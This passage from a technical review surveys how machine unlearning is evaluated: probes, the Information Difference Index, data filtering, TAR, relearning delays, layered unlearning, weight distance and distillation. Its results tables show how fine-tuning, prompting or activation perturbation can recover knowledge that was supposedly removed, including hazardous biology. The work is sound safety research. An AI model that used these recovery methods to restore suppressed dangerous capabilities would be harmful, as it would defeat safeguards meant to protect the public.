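In a network unlearned with Amnesiac, a probe identified airplanes far more often than in the reference networks, yet the network did not relearn them in any of three runs. A likely explanation is that Amnesiac trains the network to give the forgotten pictures random labels, and fine-tuning has to undo that training before the network can learn the correct label. Missing knowledge can't explain the failure, since most of the reference networks had no knowledge of airplanes and still learned them. Three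 runs are too few to establish how general the resistance is.

The Amnesiac network also suggests that a probe's excess over the reference may not come entirely from surviving knowledge of what airplanes look like. Its CKA similarity to the reference networks on airplane pictures was 0.087, compared with 0.580 for the original network, so unlearning had evidently given airplanes a new representation. A class is easy to detect when a network responds to it in an unusual way, so part of the excess may be an effect of unlearning itself.

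Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of subtraction in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* and call the difference between the unlearned and reference probe scores the forgetting gap. They study systems in which several organisations each process part of every record and send the resulting activations to another organisation that holds the labels. Leftover information matters in these systems even if all the weights stay private.

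Across seven datasets, methods that passed the usual output tests scored up to 15.4 percentage points above the reference. The raw scores looked much worse, with probes identifying the forgotten class more than 96% of the time on several datasets.

When Yu and colleagues removed randomly chosen records instead of a whole class, the probes scored about 50%, no better than chance. Random records share no feature that a linear probe could use to separate them from the rest, so the low score does not show that the network had forgotten them. Similarly, a high score for airplanes does not show that a network had learned them.

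### The Information Difference Index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, incorporate the reference model into a single score. They began with a deliberately superficial method, head distillation, which took 6.2 seconds. It freezes every layer except the last and trains that layer to copy the original outputs with the forgotten class left out.

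Of the six methods compared, head distillation came closest to the reference on a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. It came second on a comparison of output probabilities. Yet all the activations before the last layer were identical to those in the original network.

Their score, the Information Difference Index, looks at every layer ℓ. Let *Y* be 1 if a picture belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let *Z*ℓ be the activations at that layer. To estimate I(*Z*ℓ; *Y*), Jeon and colleagues keep the network fixed up to layer ℓ, reset the later layers to random weights, and train those to separate forgotten pictures from the rest. With *u* for the unlearned network, *r* for the reference and *o* for the original, the index is

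IDI = Σ [I(*Z*ℓᵘ; Y) − I(*Z*ℓʳ; Y)] / Σ [I(*Z*ℓᵒ; Y) − I(*Z*ℓʳ; Y)]

The score is 0 if the unlearned network carries as much information about the class as the reference, and 1 if it carries as much as the original. A negative value means the unlearned network carries less than the reference.

Suppose a network has only one layer to measure, and the estimates are 0.46 bits for the original, 0.42 for the unlearned network and 0.30 for the reference. The index subtracts the reference's estimate from the other two before dividing, which gives 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. Dividing without the subtraction would suggest that the unlearned network kept 0.42/0.46, or 91%, of the information, but it would also suggest that the reference kept 65%, even though it never saw the class.

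| Method | IDI on CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | IDI on ImageNet, five classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SALUN | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained classes | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |

SCRUB matches the reference closely on CIFAR-10, as it did under Yong and colleagues' probe, but keeps about half of the difference on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern, so a method's score on one dataset does not reliably predict its score on another.

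COLA does best overall, but Jeon and colleagues designed both the method and the index. COLA pulls the retained classes into tight clusters, so that pictures of the forgotten class end up inside them, and this directly reduces what the index measures. In a separate check that supports the result, Jeon and colleagues gave each network a new last layer and trained only that layer, on 2% of the data. The reference then recognised at most 41% of new pictures from the forgotten class, and COLA recognised a similarly low share, while Bad-T, SALUN and random labels exceeded 82%. The reference's 41% is close to Yong and colleagues' 45.1% for the same dataset and type of network.

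### Facts supplied by the prompt

A language model's prompt can supply the knowledge more directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. These models resisted relearning that information but could still use it when it appeared in a prompt.

The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. One version then used a small language model to choose which flagged documents to keep. The stricter version removed them all, about 8.4% of the text in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Each model trained on filtered text used 550 billion tokens, as did an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text.

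To test how well models use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. The researchers did not probe the activations, but a model that copies an answer from its prompt has to carry that answer through its activations, where a good readout could find it.

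This is consistent with the rule that a fact in the activations must also have left a trace in the weights, because the rule applies only to facts that the input does not supply.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The results were the opposite of those for filtering.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
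|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | Performs well | Resists answering correctly |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | Biology score unchanged | Protection quickly fails |

The model that had stored the fact seemed unable to use it, while the other could use it without having stored it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave broader protection, but no model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the answer in the prompt.

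Multiple-choice questions can also contain accidental clues to their answers. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a harder version, they scored each possible answer separately without showing the model the list, and the filtered models performed at chance.

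When O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the models' activations to draw out hidden knowledge, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version. They suspect that the perturbation brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice questions might have reported hidden biology knowledge in models trained on very little of it.

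They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

### Training that slows relearning

Filtering makes relearning slow because the knowledge is missing. Other methods aim for slow relearning directly. The best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which starts from a language model that has already gone through unlearning. As Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, describe it, TAR repeats two nested steps. It simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model, and then changes the weights from before the attack so that the attacked model would be as uncertain as possible. In simplified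 form, it looks for weights θ that maximise

H(attack(θ)) − λ ‖*h*(θ) − *h*(θ₀)‖²

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the attacked model's predictions. The second term keeps the activations *h* close to those of the starting model θ₀, so that the model does not collapse, and λ sets how much this matters.

This objective doesn't measure how much information the weights hold. Removing the knowledge would satisfy it, but so would any other change to the weights that makes the simulated attacks fail. Satisfying it also doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

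Later tests of TAR have been discouraging. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to image classifiers after three unlearning methods and found no added resistance. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is expensive and delicate. They cite two evaluations on language models, one by Qi and others and one in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the models' fluency and unrelated abilities. Deeb and Roger had found a similar weakness in RepNoise by searching a wider range of settings.

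In the toy model, relearning can be slow even when the table is full. Suppose the gate comes before the table, the table's entries for the correct years are 4, and the design multiplies *g* by a fixed factor of 1/100, so that the gate is fully open at *g* = 100. When the developer sets *g* to 0, the slope of the loss with respect to *g* is −0.03 instead of −3, and every change in *g* has a hundredth of its former effect.

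| Model | Size of fine-tuning step | Probability of the correct year after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Full table, closed gate | 0.1 | 25.002% |
| Blank table, open gate | 0.1 | 25.02% |
| Full table, closed gate | 1,000 | 52.5% |

At the usual step size, the model that holds all 200 bits at first learns about ten times more slowly than the one that holds none. With a step size of 1,000, *g* jumps to 30 and the correct year becomes the top answer for all 100 people, including any left out of the fine-tuning. Someone who understood the design could set *g* to 100 without fine-tuning.

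*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* gives a mathematical account of such delays. It defines the delay as the error during relearning minus the final error, added up over all the steps. For gradient descent on a suitably simple (convex) loss,

delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × (loss before relearning − loss after relearning)

The λs are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forgotten data, and their ratio is the condition number. If the ratio is large, a step small enough not to overshoot in the direction of largest curvature makes very little progress in the direction of smallest curvature. The scaled gate in the toy model is a low-curvature direction.

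The paper's unlearning method tries to raise both factors. Training in reverse on the forget set increases the loss before relearning. To increase the condition number, the method mixes fresh random numbers into the weights at each step:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α) × noise

The inequality sets only an upper limit, so raising that limit makes a long delay possible but does not guarantee one. The noise may also remove information. If α is 0.99, only 37% of each original weight is left after 100 steps, ignoring changes from training. A long delay could come from lost knowledge, a loss function whose shape slows training, or both.

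For image classifiers, variants with noise had long relearning delays under plain gradient descent, and the methods kept the same ranking at three step sizes. The results changed for an image generator, where relearning used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. There, adding both reverse training and noise, which were meant to slow relearning, made it about 4% faster. The delay fell from 538.0 to 517.2 with one existing unlearning method and from 530.4 to 506.5 with another. The paper suggests that Adam's dynamics are responsible.

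A model can also resist a held-out-fact test because of how the unlearning method structures suppression. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning suppresses all the forgotten data through one shared mechanism. Its method splits the forget set into groups and suppresses them in stages. With groups A and B, the model is first trained to forget A while still training on B, and then to forget both. This should give A its own suppression mechanism.

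In a simple classification task, relearning B after ordinary unlearning restored accuracy on A to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B restored accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%, so the information about B had survived. The protection was partly one-way because it depended on the order of the stages.

Qian and colleagues found similar barriers in a language model with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions weakened the protection. For layered RMU, it raised accuracy on earlier groups by an average of 10% when they fine-tuned on later ones. They present the method as a stack of imperfect defences, not as removal. The method resembles the toy model with separate gates.

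### Moving the weights away from the original

Other researchers try to change the stored knowledge itself. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 500 unusual airplane pictures. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognise typical airplanes even if it never trained on those particular pictures. A reference network trained without the 500 pictures recognised just under half of them as airplanes.

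After unlearning with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was near that level. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%, while the reference stayed below 50%. Because this fine-tuning did not help the reference, the extra accuracy must have come from the unlearned weights.

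Fine-tuning on pictures the network had never trained on had a somewhat weaker effect. Storing the weights less precisely did not bring the knowledge back at all, although that has worked on language models.

The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance from the original network. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried to increase the distance. One method adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained pictures. Another trains on the retained pictures while rewarding distance from the original weights θ₀, in effect minimising

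loss on retained data − λ ‖θ − θ₀‖

Both methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones, but they also had some of the lowest accuracies on ordinary test pictures.

However, a large distance does not by itself remove anything, as the original toy table of ones and zeros shows. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Change to the toy model | Distance moved | Birth-year information left |
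|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | 1 | 200 bits |
| Overwrite each row with a random year | About 12 | None |
| Multiply the whole table by 10 | 90 | 200 bits |

Overwriting changes two entries by 1 in each of about 75 rows, for a distance of √150, or about 12. Multiplying by 10 changes 100 entries by 9 each, for a distance of 90, but every birth year can still be read from the table.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They made Llama models forget invented authors, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of forgotten and retained data. The figures below are for a model with about a billion weights. A higher extraction score means the model reproduces more of the forgotten text.

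| Model | Distance moved | Extraction score before fine-tuning | Extraction score after | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, trained on retained data only | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.520 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, milder | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, stronger | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.463 |

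Forget-Retain Pruning, the paper's own method, sets weights to zero if they matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Selective Pruning moved the weights farther than either version of Forget-Retain Pruning, but the model recovered more of the forgotten text. Even the model pruned with the stronger version of Forget-Retain Pruning recovered more than the reference did, and its general ability was more than a fifth lower.

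Across 30 models that still worked normally, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Excluding the models made with the paper's own method, it was −0.10. In the larger of the two Llama models, it was slightly positive, at +0.13.

Chen and colleagues propose a score that considers which weights moved. For each weight *w*, they measure how strongly its input is active on forgotten data (*f*) and on retained data (*r*), and compute two kinds of importance:

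*F* = |*w*| × *f*/*r*  and  *R* = |*w*| × *r*/*f*

The score is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and *F*, minus their cosine similarity to *R*. It is high if unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for the forgotten data. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 with the paper's own method excluded.

That is a large improvement, but the score mostly separates pruning from methods that change all the weights a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks those methods only coarsely. They explain why the score works by noting that fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activation that feeds it, so training on retained data barely changes weights that respond mainly to forgotten data. An edit could therefore survive such training only because the training barely changed the edited weights. Training on forgotten data as well, as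 they did for these correlations, is a harder test.

### Starting from fresh weights

If a model's old weights are the problem, a developer can train new ones. In distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used distillation to separate the effect of a model's outputs from the effect of its starting weights. The teacher was a reference model that had never learned the forbidden subject. One student started from the weights of a model that knew the subject, and another started from random weights.

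Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly. During later fine-tuning on the forbidden subject, the student whose weights had once held the knowledge relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. Because the two had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, this is strong evidence that the difference came from their starting weights. Kodama and colleagues' imitating networks had shown similar resistance when fine-tuned on all combinations.

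In practice, the teacher would usually be an unlearned model. The student can then learn about the forgotten facts only from the teacher's outputs. If the student's starting weights and the training questions contain no information about a fact *Y*,

I(Y; student's weights) ≤ I(Y; teacher's outputs)

Distillation removes hidden knowledge only if the teacher's outputs do not reveal it. A toy teacher with a closed gate gives every birth year a probability of 25%, so its student learns none of the 200 bits. But if unlearning has trained the teacher to give the correct year a probability of zero, a student that copies it faithfully learns all 200 bits.

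Training a new student also takes a lot of compute. A variant that needs less compute partly resets the network by adding noise to its weights before distillation. More noise makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the damage. Too little leaves the old knowledge in place, and the right amount probably depends on the model and the subject, so developers would still have to run relearning tests. The experiments were also small, with models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

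### The three results side by side

The table compares the main kinds of model by activation readout, relearning test and comparison with a reference model. A dash means the experiments gave no result for that test.

| Kind of model | Activation readout | Relearning test | Comparison with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained without airplanes | Probe recognises 45% of airplanes | 7 of 10 runs relearn, in 44–48 passes | Is the reference |
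| Classifier unlearned with SSD | Probe recognises 70% | All 3 runs relearn, in 25–35 passes | Easier to read and faster to relearn |
| Classifier unlearned with Amnesiac | Probe recognises 75% | None of 3 runs relearns | Easier to read but harder to relearn |
| Language model with filtered training data | Fact can appear if the prompt supplies it | Withstands 10,000 steps | Is approximately a reference |
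| Language model unlearned with RMU, hazardous biology | Logit lens finds little | Ten unrelated examples restore most of the accuracy | – |
| Toy model with a full table and a scaled gate | Nothing to read | Slow with small steps, immediate with large ones | Slower than the reference with small steps |
| Classifier treated with SCRUB, then TAR | – | Forgotten pictures return | Recovers far more than the reference |
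| Classifier with weights pushed away from the original | – | Much less recovery than with earlier methods | Closer to the reference, with lower test accuracy |
| Student distilled into random weights | – | Slow | Relearns at about the reference's rate |
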